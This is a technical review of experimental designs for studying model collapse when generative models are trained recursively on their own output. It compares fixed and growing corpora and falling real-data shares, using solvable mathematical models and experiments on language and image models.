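# Experimental designs for simulating recursive training on synthetic data: fixed versus growing corpora and shrinking shares of real data

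## How a recursive training experiment is built

Generative models, the programs that write text or produce images, learn from very large collections of existing material, much of it copied from the web. People publish the output of these models on the web, so the next collection contains some of it. A recursive training experiment imitates that cycle on a small scale. Researchers train a model, let it generate data, train a second model on a corpus (a body of training data) that contains the generated data, and repeat this for several generations. They run these experiments because they fear *model collapse*, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes as performance that degrades as more generated data goes into training. Papers define the term differently, and *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counted eight definitions across 28 papers.

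Researchers can't rerun the web's history, so every experiment simulates it with a rule for what goes into each new training corpus. These rules vary widely, and two otherwise similar experiments can get opposite results because of the rule alone.

### The loop, step by step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the tokens that actually come next in the corpus more likely. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

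*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) describes a recursive training loop small enough to follow in full. Instead of natural language, it uses logical expressions such as *not (True and False)*, which a computer can check for correctness.

1. They produce a first corpus of 10,000 different expressions, all of which evaluate to True. This is the real data.
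2. They train a small GPT-style model, with about 10.6 million parameters, on that corpus.
3. They sample 10,000 new expressions from the trained model. This is synthetic data.
4. They assemble the next corpus from real and synthetic expressions, following a rule that they fixed before the run.
5. They train a new model from scratch on the new corpus and go back to step 3, until they have 50 generations.

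Data counts as "real" in these experiments if researchers treat its source as the genuine one and measure all later drift against it. The data can itself be machine-generated. A short program wrote those 10,000 expressions, and the real data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) is TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated.

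The researchers also score the model at each generation. Briesch and colleagues could check the generated expressions directly, but for ordinary text the usual method is to keep some real data out of every corpus and measure how well each model predicts it. A falling score doesn't prove that synthetic data did the damage, because any further training changes a model that carries on from its predecessor. To control for this, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trains a second line of models from the same starting point, for the same amount of training, on a fresh slice of real text at every generation, so that the two lines differ only in the source of their text.

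### Test loss and perplexity

Test loss is the average prediction error per token on the held-out real data. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

If the held-out text continues with two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the errors are 0.69 and 2.08, so the test loss is about 1.39. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 in this case. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a later model gives the same two tokens probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the loss rises to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8. Adding 0.69 to the loss always doubles the perplexity, so a difference that looks small in a table of losses can be large. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' runs with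 a 9-million-parameter model, the loss rose from 1.82 to 2.91 by the tenth generation under replacement, which raised the perplexity from about 6 to about 18.

Both numbers are averages over mostly ordinary text, so a model can get worse at rare material while they hardly change. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) also points out that perplexity mainly reflects fluency and does not measure how many facts a model has retained.

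### What the experimenter has to choose

Designing a recursive training experiment means deciding how large the first corpus should be, how much synthetic data each generation adds, what happens to the old data, how much fresh real data to add (if any), how many generations to run, and how to score the results.

The first corpus is often tiny by the standards of commercial models. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, started from 1,023 photographs of flowers, while TinyStories has 470 million tokens. The number of generations also varies widely. Martínez and colleagues trained four image models in a row; Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, ran simple statistical models for 100 generations and language models for about ten. The computing budget usually limits the number of generations,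 but it is not always the only consideration. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues chose six stages because they could not reliably observe collapse with fewer, and more would have strained their computing budget. This was sensible for their purpose, which was to test a remedy for collapse, but it is a poor guide to how soon collapse happens in general because they chose the length of the run partly to show the effect.

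Scores range from test loss to measures of variety. Briesch and colleagues count how many edits separate one generated expression from another. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, convert a model's answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and track how spread out those lists are. They also ran their loop twice, once restarting from the same base model at every generation and once carrying the weights (the trained parameters) forward. Whether to restart or carry the weights forward is a seventh design choice, which many papers mention only briefly.

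### Five designs

The main designs differ in what happens to the old data and what new data is added. Below, n is the size of the first corpus, and generation 1 is the model trained only on real data.

In **replacement**, the first model trains on real data, and each later model trains only on the output of the one before it. The corpus stays at n items.

**Size-matched replacement** also discards everything but the latest model's output, but generation t receives t × n items of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who call this "replace-multiple", needed it as a control. A corpus that grows gives later models more to learn from, and without the control nobody could tell whether keeping old data helps or whether having more data of any kind would do. (The match covers corpus size only. The latest model has to generate t × n items, where accumulation asks it for n.)

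**Accumulation** keeps all earlier real and synthetic data unchanged and adds a new synthetic batch each round, so the corpus grows without limit.

In **fixed-budget subsampling**, the pool grows in the same way, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. Kazdan and colleagues call this "accumulate-subsample" and use it because computing power may not keep up with the supply of synthetic data.

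In **rewriting with fresh additions**, the design of Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, the latest model regenerates the whole previous corpus, including the human text added one generation earlier, so no old text survives unchanged. The researchers then add one new portion of human text.

| Design | Generation t (from t = 2) trains on | Corpus size |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | n items from model t − 1 | n |
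| Size-matched replacement | t × n items from model t − 1 | t × n |
| Accumulation | the n original real items, plus n items from each of models 1 to t − 1 | t × n |
| Fixed-budget subsampling | n items picked at random from the pool that accumulation would use | n |
| Rewriting with fresh additions | the previous corpus as regenerated by model t − 1, plus n new real items | t × n |

### How fast the real-data share falls

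The real-data share is the fraction of one generation's corpus that is real. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write any training mix as a weighted sum, with one weight for the real data and one for each earlier model. The weights add up to 1, and the weight for the real data is the real-data share. The share does not determine how many items the corpus contains, which Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, treat as a separate choice at every generation.

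Under replacement, matched for size or not, the share is 1 for the first generation and 0 from then on.

In a fixed mixture, the experimenter sets the share of real data and keeps it constant. Gu and colleagues take a fraction α of each generation's training data from the same 1,000 short passages and the rest from the previous model. Bakshi and Chakraborty draw a new sample of real data for each generation. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) does the same with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A 20 percent share of real data therefore means a fixed stock of real information in Gu and colleagues' design and a growing supply in the other two.

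When data accumulate in equal batches, the real share at generation t is 1/t, because the model trains on t batches of n items and only one batch is real. Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuning runs follow this rule, with a corpus of roughly 12,500 × t examples. Fixed-budget subsampling has the same share on average, because a random sample mirrors the pool. Rewriting with fresh additions also has this share, since one portion out of t is new human text. (Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues list their six stages as 100, 50, 33, 25, 20 and 15 percent real; the last should be about 17.) The three designs differ in which real data make up the share. At the sixth generation, when it is 1/6, accumulation includes all n original items unchanged, while subsampling includes about a sixth of them. Rewriting includes n real items that no earlier model has seen, alongside older text, the first portion of which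 has been rewritten five times. A plot of results against the real-data share would hide these differences, because all three experiments would be at the same point on the axis.

A corpus of constant size can also lose its real data gradually. In what Briesch and colleagues call the incremental data cycle, each round replaces a fraction λ of the corpus with new synthetic data. If real and synthetic items are replaced at the same rate, a fraction (1 − λ)^t of the original real data remains after t rounds. With λ = 0.1, 35 percent of the corpus is still real after ten rounds, against 9 percent for accumulation in equal batches. By the 34th round the corpus with replacement has the smaller real share, and after 50 rounds it is 0.5 percent real, against 2 percent for the accumulated one. Which schedule looks harsher therefore depends on whether an experiment stops at ten generations or runs to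 50.

When fresh real data keeps arriving and nobody deletes or rewrites it, the share of real data in the corpus has a floor. Suppose the first batch of n items is all real, and each later batch is the same size but only a fraction f of it is real. Generation t trains on all t batches, so the real share is (1 + f(t − 1))/t, or f + (1 − f)/t, which falls toward f as t grows. Briesch and colleagues' expanding data cycle has f = 0.1 in its basic version, and its corpus is still 11.8 percent real at the fiftieth generation. The floor stays at f only if real data grows as fast as synthetic data. If people add the same number of pages each year while machine output multiplies, f falls, which lowers the floor.

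The share of real data falls fastest when the synthetic batch grows with the corpus. In each round, Martínez and colleagues add a synthetic batch whose size is a multiple of the corpus so far, and they tried multiples of 0.5, 1 and 2. With a multiple of 2, the corpus triples each round while the amount of real data stays the same, so the real share after t rounds is 1/3^t. After five rounds that is 1/243, or about 0.4 percent, compared with 17 percent if each batch were the size of the original real dataset. Both schedules count as accumulation because neither deletes any data.

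| Schedule | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal synthetic batches | 50% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| Swap out 10% per round | 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Equal batches, each 10% fresh real data | 55% | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Add twice the existing total | 33% | 0.4% | 0.002% | effectively 0 |

The papers use α for different quantities. In Gu and colleagues and in Bakshi and Chakraborty, it is the fraction of real data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), it is the synthetic fraction of the newest batch, and in Martínez and colleagues it is the multiple just described, which can exceed 1.

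### Three kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence comes from generative models simple enough to solve exactly. For example, Turgeman and Tirer estimate the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, draw new points partly from their own estimate, and estimate again. This kind of analysis can establish what happens after infinitely many generations, which no computer run can, and it can identify which term in the error makes the model worse. Its limitation is that the model usually has exactly the right form for the data, so all the error comes from having finitely many samples, whereas a neural network trained on human language has other sources of error too.

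Training experiments run the recursive loop with real neural networks. They can show that two designs lead to different results with everything else held equal, and they capture effects that the mathematics leaves out. They also take a lot of compute, because each generation requires training a model and then sampling a corpus from it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used small models and simple stories for that reason, and compute limits kept Briesch and colleagues to one run for most of their settings. A loss curve that stays flat for five generations might still rise in later ones.

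Only measurements of the web can show which schedule is close to reality. Experimenters set the share of real data themselves, but text on the web isn't labelled as human-written or synthetic. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that studies of recursive training establish collapse and trace its course, but that none offers a way to determine how contaminated an unlabelled corpus is. Even a perfect count of machine-written pages wouldn't show how they affect models, because there is no second web without those pages on which to train a model for comparison.

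## What solvable mathematical models show about fixed and growing samples

The simplest exactly solvable version of the loop uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe solved it for replacement in *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024), and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended their argument to accumulation. Linear regression is much simpler than a language model, but it gives a formula for the error under each design, and the formulas differ only because the designs treat old data differently.

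### Repeated linear regression

Each example has a label and d input features drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The true label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ² (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The first model estimates the d weights from T real examples by least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on those examples. To make synthetic data, the researchers keep the same T inputs, compute the model's prediction for each one, and add fresh noise of variance σ². The next model learns from these new labels. The generation number is n, starting with n = 1 for the model trained on real data.

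Test error here is the average squared error on new real examples, minus σ², because even a perfect model can't predict the noise. A perfect model therefore scores 0. The first model scores, on average,

c = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

This is above zero because the fitted weights partly reflect the noise in the T examples. More features make it larger, and more examples make it smaller. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101, c is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The results for later generations are as follows.

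| Design | Expected test error at generation n | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | c × n | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| Size-matched replacement | c × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Accumulation | c × (1 + 1/4 + ... + 1/n²), at most c × π²/6 | 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.164 |

Under replacement, the new labels are the previous model's predictions plus fresh noise. Fitting them recovers the previous weights, including their existing error, and adds a new error whose expected size is the same in each generation. These errors are independent, so their expected squares add. Size-matched replacement instead gives generation k as many as k × T examples, and averaging the noise over more examples reduces the new expected squared error to c/k.

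When data accumulate, model n trains on n batches. Model n − 1 is the best fit to the old batches, and the new labels are that model's predictions plus noise, so without the noise model n would be identical to model n − 1. The noise shifts the weights, but the new batch is only 1/n of the corpus, so the shift is 1/n of what it would be under replacement. The added error is proportional to the square of the shift, so model n adds c/n², where c is the error each model adds under replacement. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... approaches π²/6, about 1.645, so the error never rises more than 65 percent above the first model's.

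Accumulating data doesn't average out the first model's error, because every later batch repeats it. The generation 10 model trains on ten times as much data as the first model, but its error is 55 percent higher. Ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to about 0.009, a seventeenth of the error with the accumulated corpus.

In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define model collapse as test error that grows without limit, however slowly. Size-matched replacement collapses by that definition and accumulation does not. In practice the difference can be very small, because size-matched replacement would need more than 12,000 generations to reach the error that plain replacement has after ten.

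The formulas assume that the true relationship is linear, T is at least d + 2, the features are independent with equal variance, and the generator adds noise of exactly the right size. The most important assumption is that the inputs never change. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) point out in *When Models Don't Collapse* that earlier models in this line of work only label data and don't generate it. The loop therefore can't lose variety in its inputs. It is closer to a web where people keep asking the same questions and machines answer them than to one where machines write everything.

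All the damage also comes from noise in the labels. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an older analysis by Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) that has no such noise but penalizes large weights at every fit. The penalty reduces overfitting at first, but after enough rounds it shrinks the predictions to zero, so a small systematic bias can make recursive training fail even without random error.

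Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the π²/6 bound beyond regression to a large class of standard distributions called exponential families. According to Barzilai and Shamir, that proof fixes the number of generations first and then lets the sample size go to infinity. It therefore gives no guarantee when the sample is finite and the share of real data keeps falling.

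### Repeated Gaussian fitting

A model can estimate the mean and variance of a Gaussian, or bell curve, and then draw new points. Because this generates whole data items instead of labels, the data can lose variety.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, consider the case where the mean is known. Each generation estimates the variance from n samples, then draws n new ones for the next generation. This multiplies the variance by a random factor that is 1 on average, so the average variance over many runs stays at its original value. The variance in a typical run still shrinks, because equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 50 percent rise followed by a 50 percent fall leaves 75 percent of the original. Xu and colleagues prove that the probability of the variance being below any given positive threshold approaches 1 as the number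 of generations grows. The average stays constant only because a few very rare runs have an enormous variance.

Xu and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times with n = 100 and an original variance of 1. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10 percent of runs after 100 generations and in more than 70 percent after 500. By generation 500, the largest variance in any run was above 10,000. The expected squared error of the variance after t generations is (1 + 2/n)^t − 1, or about 20,000 at t = 500. They report only that the average squared error in their simulation exceeded 12,000. If it was well below 20,000, the likely reason is that 10,000 runs contain too few extreme cases.

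Averaging the variance over runs would therefore show no loss of variety, while the median run would show collapse. Xu and colleagues prefer to define collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single run, because developers of large language models can't afford to repeat the process many times and average the results. This definition seems right for language models, and it is a reason to distrust a mean score from a few runs.

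Under accumulation the variance survives. Kazdan and colleagues proved that for a one-dimensional Gaussian its expected value falls towards

sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

times the original. This is about 0.84 for n = 10 and 0.98 for n = 100. The formula is the limit of a product, (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/4n)(1 − 1/9n)..., in which the squares appear for the same reason as in regression: batch k is only 1/k of the pool. The first factor has nothing to do with synthetic data. It is the ordinary underestimate that their formula makes when it fits a small sample of real data. With n = 10, the first model is already down to 0.90 on average, and infinitely many generations of synthetic data only take it from there to 0.84. The squared error of the mean also levels off, and for large n its limit is π²/6 times the first model's error.

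### Growing the sample without keeping old data

Size-matched replacement lets the sample grow in proportion to the generation number, but its error still grows without bound. Xu and colleagues calculated how much faster the sample must grow to keep the error bounded. For repeated estimates of a Gaussian mean, generation t adds an error inversely proportional to its sample size. If the sample grows as t^a, the total error stays finite for any a above 1, so linear growth is the borderline case. If the sample doubles each generation, the total error never exceeds twice that of the model trained on real data.

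This holds for estimates that are right on average, or nearly so. Random errors partly cancel across generations, but a bias pushes the estimate the same way each time. If the bias shrinks only as 1/√n, the sample must grow faster than t², and with slower growth the estimate almost certainly drifts away. At the hundredth generation, a sample growing as t^1.1 is 158 times its original size, while one growing as t^2.1 is nearly 16,000 times its original size. Many standard estimators have a bias that shrinks as 1/n, which is fast enough to be harmless. If the bias stays the same regardless of sample size, no growth schedule helps.

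One of their simulations shows how hard it can be to spot this in advance. It compares two ways of estimating a mean from 200 samples. One averages only half the samples, while the other averages all 200 and adds a small constant, which biases the estimate. Both have the same expected squared error in a single step, so an experimenter who tests one generation can't tell which is safer. The set-up implies that after 100 generations, the biased estimator's squared error is about 50 times the other's.

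Xu and colleagues also calculated how often a model trained only on synthetic data ends up closer to the truth than the model trained on real data. In the Gaussian case, the probability is always below one half and doesn't depend on the sample size. With a single parameter and samples of constant size, their formula gives about 35 percent at the second generation and 19 percent at the tenth. The probability is lower with more parameters. A single run in which the score improves is therefore weak evidence that a design is safe, at least for very simple models.

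### When accumulation works and when it fails

Barzilai and Shamir ask whether accumulation is safe in general. They study maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Ordinary language-model training approximates this method. Again, n is the number of samples per generation.

They prove that accumulation works under these conditions:

- Which data points are possible doesn't depend on the parameters.
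- Near the true parameters, the log-probability of the data changes smoothly as the parameters change.
- The data carry some information about every direction in which the parameters could move.

Then, with high probability, the error after any chosen number of generations is at most a constant times 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and this bound doesn't grow with the number of generations. The sample per generation must grow with the length of the loop, but only as a power of the logarithm of that length. This is much slower than the faster-than-linear growth that replacement needs. The bound holds even as the real-data share goes to zero. The main step of the proof is again a sum of 1/t².

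Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately. They point out that language models give every token a probability above zero, which satisfies the first condition, and that standard training techniques help with smoothness. The third condition looks harder to meet. In many networks, one can scale one layer up and the next one down without changing any output, so no amount of data carries information about the layers' relative scale. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no minimum sample size for any real model.

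They also show that accumulation can fail badly without such conditions. In their first counterexample, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The available models can leak some probability into the range from 2 to 3, partly as a narrow spike that gets much narrower as the leak grows. The first model fits the real data almost perfectly, with a leak of roughly 1/(4n). But when it generates n samples, there is a fixed chance, however large n is, that at least one lands between 2 and 3. If one does, the second model fits best by placing a sharp spike on that point, which requires a large leak. The second model is then far from the real distribution, although half of its training data is real.

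In that example, the family of models depends on n. A second, more complicated construction uses the same family for every sample size, and the number of generations before collapse grows with n, but as slowly as one likes. Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial. In both, a tiny change in a parameter changes the distribution enormously, and they doubt that a counterexample could avoid this. Still, the examples show that keeping old data doesn't protect every model that can learn from real data.

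Kazdan and colleagues found a failure in kernel density estimation, a standard method that places a small bump over each data point and adds the bumps up. Sampling from the result blurs the data slightly in the same way at every generation, so the blur doesn't cancel out as random noise does. The blur added at generation k affects only 1/k of the pool, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so with bumps of fixed width the estimate spreads out forever, although very slowly. If the bumps get narrower as the pool grows, which is how practitioners usually set them, the spread stays finite.

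The regression loop would behave the same way. If every new batch of labels had the same systematic error b, accumulation would move the model by b/n at generation n, and these shifts would add up without limit. The π²/6 bound applies only to random errors.

### Adding fresh real data to the pool

The models discussed so far add no new human data after the first generation. Turgeman and Tirer study a model in which each new batch can contain some, and all samples are pooled without distinguishing real from synthetic. In November 2026, they published an exact criterion for when repeated Gaussian fitting recovers the true distribution in the long run.

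Whether the error goes to zero depends on the fraction of each new batch that is real and the fraction of the whole pool that the batch makes up. If the product of these two fractions, summed over all generations, is infinite, the error goes to zero. Otherwise, it settles at some positive value.

With equal batches, the batch at generation t makes up about 1/t of the pool. If a constant fraction f of each batch is real, the sum of f/t over all generations is infinite, so the error eventually disappears, even if f is only 1 percent. The error also disappears if the real fraction falls to zero as slowly as 1/ln t. If it falls as 1/√t or 1/t, the sum is finite and the error never disappears. In the 1/√t case, the number of real samples in the pool still grows to infinity, and someone who could pick them out would recover the true distribution. A model that trains on the mixture can't recover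 it, because the synthetic samples keep repeating the model's early errors.

The criterion also covers pools that grow faster. If each new batch is as large as the whole pool before it, its weight is always one half, and a real fraction that falls as 1/t is enough to meet the criterion. But that requires the amount of new real data to grow almost as fast as the pool. With a constant number of new human pages per round, the sum is finite. Even so, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its value for the first real batch alone, with or without fresh real data.

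Long-run recovery can be extremely slow. While less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as it would with purely real data, though the error is larger. Above one half, it falls more slowly. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data at 90 percent synthetic and about 10^15 times as much at 99 percent, which is unattainable in practice. Turgeman and Tirer also calculated the potential benefit of a perfect detector of synthetic samples, which would allow training on the real samples alone. When 90 to 95 percent of each new batch is synthetic, a pool of a million samples contains about a thousand times as many real samples as would be needed to match the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool.

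A short experiment could easily miss the recovery and show only degradation. In their simulation, which started with 20 real samples and added 10 per generation, the error rose at first whenever more than about 65 percent of each batch was synthetic. At 90 percent synthetic it rose by 25 percent before it began to fall, and at 99 percent it rose by 62 percent before falling. With no fresh real data, it rose by 74 percent and stayed there.

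### Constant shares of real data

For corpora of constant size with a constant mix, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* that retraining remains stable if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough. According to Barzilai and Shamir, the proof requires most of each generation's training data to be real. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading this kind of condition as a minimum. It is sufficient, but a loop that violates it may still be stable, and when data accumulate, the real share can go to zero without the error growing forever.

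*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a more pessimistic result for regression models, where collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data goes to zero. This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, who allow a synthetic share of 99 percent.

The two results describe different situations. As Barzilai and Shamir note, the analysis in *Strong Model Collapse* has no loop. A model trains once on a mixture of real data and synthetic data from a fixed source that differs from the real one. If 10 percent of the data comes from a source whose average is off by 1, the average of the mixture is off by 0.1, and collecting more of the same mixture won't change that. *Strong Model Collapse* also finds that synthetic data generally harms larger models more when it differs a lot from the real data. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the synthetic data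 comes from the latest model, which improves as real data arrives, so the synthetic data improves too. Which result is more relevant to the web depends on whether the flaws in machine-written text shrink as models get better or persist from one model to the next.

### A fixed budget and a window of recent models

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a solvable model that is closer to language. For a given context, the model is a table of how often each next token appeared in the training data. It then samples n new tokens at those frequencies to train the next generation.

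Under replacement, a token that fails to appear in one corpus has probability zero from then on. Eventually only one token is left, which Seddik and colleagues call total collapse. They prove that this takes between about n and n² generations on average, and their simulations suggest that the true figure is nearer to n. Rare tokens vanish much earlier. Each token's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability.

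If every corpus also contains the original N real tokens, total collapse generally no longer happens. Seddik and colleagues advise keeping the amount of synthetic data exponentially smaller than the amount of real data, so that later models stay close to the first. This advice is probably too strict. It comes from an upper bound on the drift, which guarantees small drift if the advice is followed but doesn't show that drift becomes large otherwise. In their own formula, variety stays near its original value even when synthetic tokens far outnumber a large set of real ones.

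They also simulated two designs that keep the corpus the same size but draw on more than one earlier model. In one, each generation trains on the output of a fixed number of the most recent models. The other uses fixed-budget subsampling. They ran each version 100 times for 500 generations, with only ten items per corpus and 52 possible tokens.

A wider window delayed total collapse but didn't prevent it. When the models sampled from all earlier generations, quality still fell at first but soon levelled off, and only one run in 100 collapsed to a single token within the 500 generations.

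Real data in the corpus can't explain much of this difference. By generation 500, each item has a 1 in 500 chance of being real, so only about one corpus in fifty contains any real item. Output from early generations protects the later models because it still has most of the original variety. If one model happens to produce only one distinct token, the next can recover by sampling from older material. With a fixed window, the varied material eventually drops out. In an experiment, discarding old synthetic data can therefore matter as much as discarding real data.

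### What the equations leave out

The regression, Gaussian and token-frequency results cover only the error that comes from finite samples. A real language model also makes errors because it can't represent the true distribution exactly, and if such an error recurs at each generation, accumulating data doesn't dilute it fast enough. The token-frequency model also treats every context separately. A neural network shares its parameters across contexts, so it might keep producing a rare word because the word appears in similar sentences, or it might spread an error from one context to many others.

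Most of these models also generate data by sampling from the full distribution they have learned, whereas text generators often cut off unlikely words. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyses synthetic data that lacks the rare items, or tails, of the real distribution. As Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise, a model trained only on such data can't reduce its error at the rate it would with real data, however much synthetic data it has. Adding enough real data solves the problem, and the amount needed depends on how much of the tail is missing.

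In these models, every sample goes into the next corpus, good or bad, while on the web people choose what to publish and developers filter what they collect. Barzilai and Shamir cite several theoretical papers in which even a little feedback from the real world greatly reduces the risk of collapse. Selection could also increase that risk if it favours the same kind of text each time, because it would add another bias in one direction at every generation.

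## Experiments that keep the corpus at a fixed size

The solvable models that lose all their variety draw the same number of samples at every generation, and several of the first experiments with neural networks worked the same way. A fixed size makes results easy to compare because every model gets the same amount of data and can train for the same number of steps. When a later model scores worse than the first, the cause is the content of the corpus, not its size. A fixed corpus also takes less computation than a growing one. Cai, Wang and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, name the extra computation as a drawback of accumulating old data.

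The disadvantage is that adding new data requires removing old data. If synthetic items replace 9,000 of the 10,000 real items in a corpus, two things change for the next model. It trains on 9,000 synthetic items, which may introduce errors, and it loses nine tenths of the real data, which would hurt performance even if nothing replaced it. A drop in the score doesn't show how much each change contributed. To find out, researchers would have to train another model on the remaining 1,000 real items alone, and most of the experiments below lack that control.

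### Fine-tuning on generated Wikipedia text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested replacement on a language model. They started with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34.

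To make the next corpus, they cut the real training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They used beam search, which here tracked five likely continuations at once and kept the most probable one. The continuations made a synthetic corpus as large as the original, and a model without error would have reproduced the original text. They fine-tuned the next model on the continuations and repeated this until nine models had trained on synthetic text. They ran the whole chain five times. The prompts came from the real articles every time, so even the all-synthetic corpora depended on human text.

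The experiment had two versions. In one, only the first model trained on original text, and each model trained for five epochs, or passes over the corpus. In the other, each later model also received a random 10 percent of the original data, and the models trained for ten epochs.

Shumailov and colleagues plot the perplexity of each generation but don't list the values. They report that performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points without original text, which would raise perplexity from 34 to between 54 and 62 and test loss by about 0.5 to 0.6. With 10 percent of the original text, the plotted perplexities lie between roughly 32 and 42, and the researchers call the damage minor. Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning, so "collapse" here doesn't mean the models stopped working.

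The two versions differ in the number of epochs as well as in whether they keep 10 percent real data, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the real data alone. Ten passes over mostly synthetic text may pull a model further from real language than five, in which case the real data helped more than the gap suggests. Or the longer training may have given each model a better fit to the task, in which case the real data helped less. Running the two missing combinations (five epochs with real text, ten without) would have separated the two effects. The comparison within each version is sounder because the number of epochs stays the same. In both versions, the models trained on generated text did worse than the one trained on real text.

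The model from which each generation starts training also matters. Shumailov and colleagues used the model that did best on real validation text as the base for later generations, so the corpus could contain no real data while the weights still held what an earlier model had learned from real articles. They note that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

Shumailov and colleagues also had the first model score the text that later models wrote. A growing share of this text was assigned a high probability by the first model, but there was also a growing tail of sequences that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture, while the last model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Much of the generated text was repetitive. To test whether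 this caused the decline, they penalized repetition during generation, but the models got worse and their perplexity roughly doubled.

The paper describes collapse as inevitable. Its proofs assume that each generation is trained only on the latest model's output and that the sample size never changes. In the language experiment, one small model clearly declined under nearly the same conditions. That experiment can't show what happens when people keep the old text and add to it.

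### Three loops for image models

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) varied the supply of real data more systematically. In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trains only on generated images. In the synthetic augmentation loop, it trains on generated images and the first model's real images. In the fresh data loop, it trains on generated images and a new sample of real ones.

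They used the image generator StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. From the second generation on, the corpora had the following sizes:

| Loop | Images | Real images | Synthetic images at generation t | Real-data share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Faces | 0 | 70,000 | 0 |
| Fully synthetic | Digits | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
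| Synthetic augmentation | Faces | the same 70,000 | 70,000 × (t − 1) | 1/t |
| Synthetic augmentation | Digits | the same 60,000 | 60,000 | 50% |
| Fresh data | Digits | 2,000 new ones | 2,000 | 50% |

In Alemohammad and colleagues' augmentation loop, the face corpus grows by 70,000 images per generation, so that run is an accumulation experiment. Only the digit corpus has a fixed size. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarizes their results as showing that only the fresh data loop avoids degradation. This matches what they reported, but the summary doesn't mention that the augmentation loop covers both designs.

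They scored the models in three ways. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the overall statistics of generated and real images after another neural network has converted both into lists of numbers. A lower score is better. They used a different network for the digits, so the two sets of FID scores aren't comparable. Precision measures quality as the fraction of generated images that lie close to some real image. Recall measures variety as the fraction of real images that lie close to some generated image.

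In the fully synthetic loop, FID rose and recall fell for both faces and digits. In the augmentation loop, which kept the original digits in every corpus, FID still rose, but much less. Over ten generations, the FID plot for digits has a scale up to about 200 for the fully synthetic loop and up to 10 for the augmentation loop. This difference can't be attributed to the real data alone, because the augmentation loop also trained on twice as many images. Keeping the real images also slowed the decline in the face experiment, but didn't stop it.

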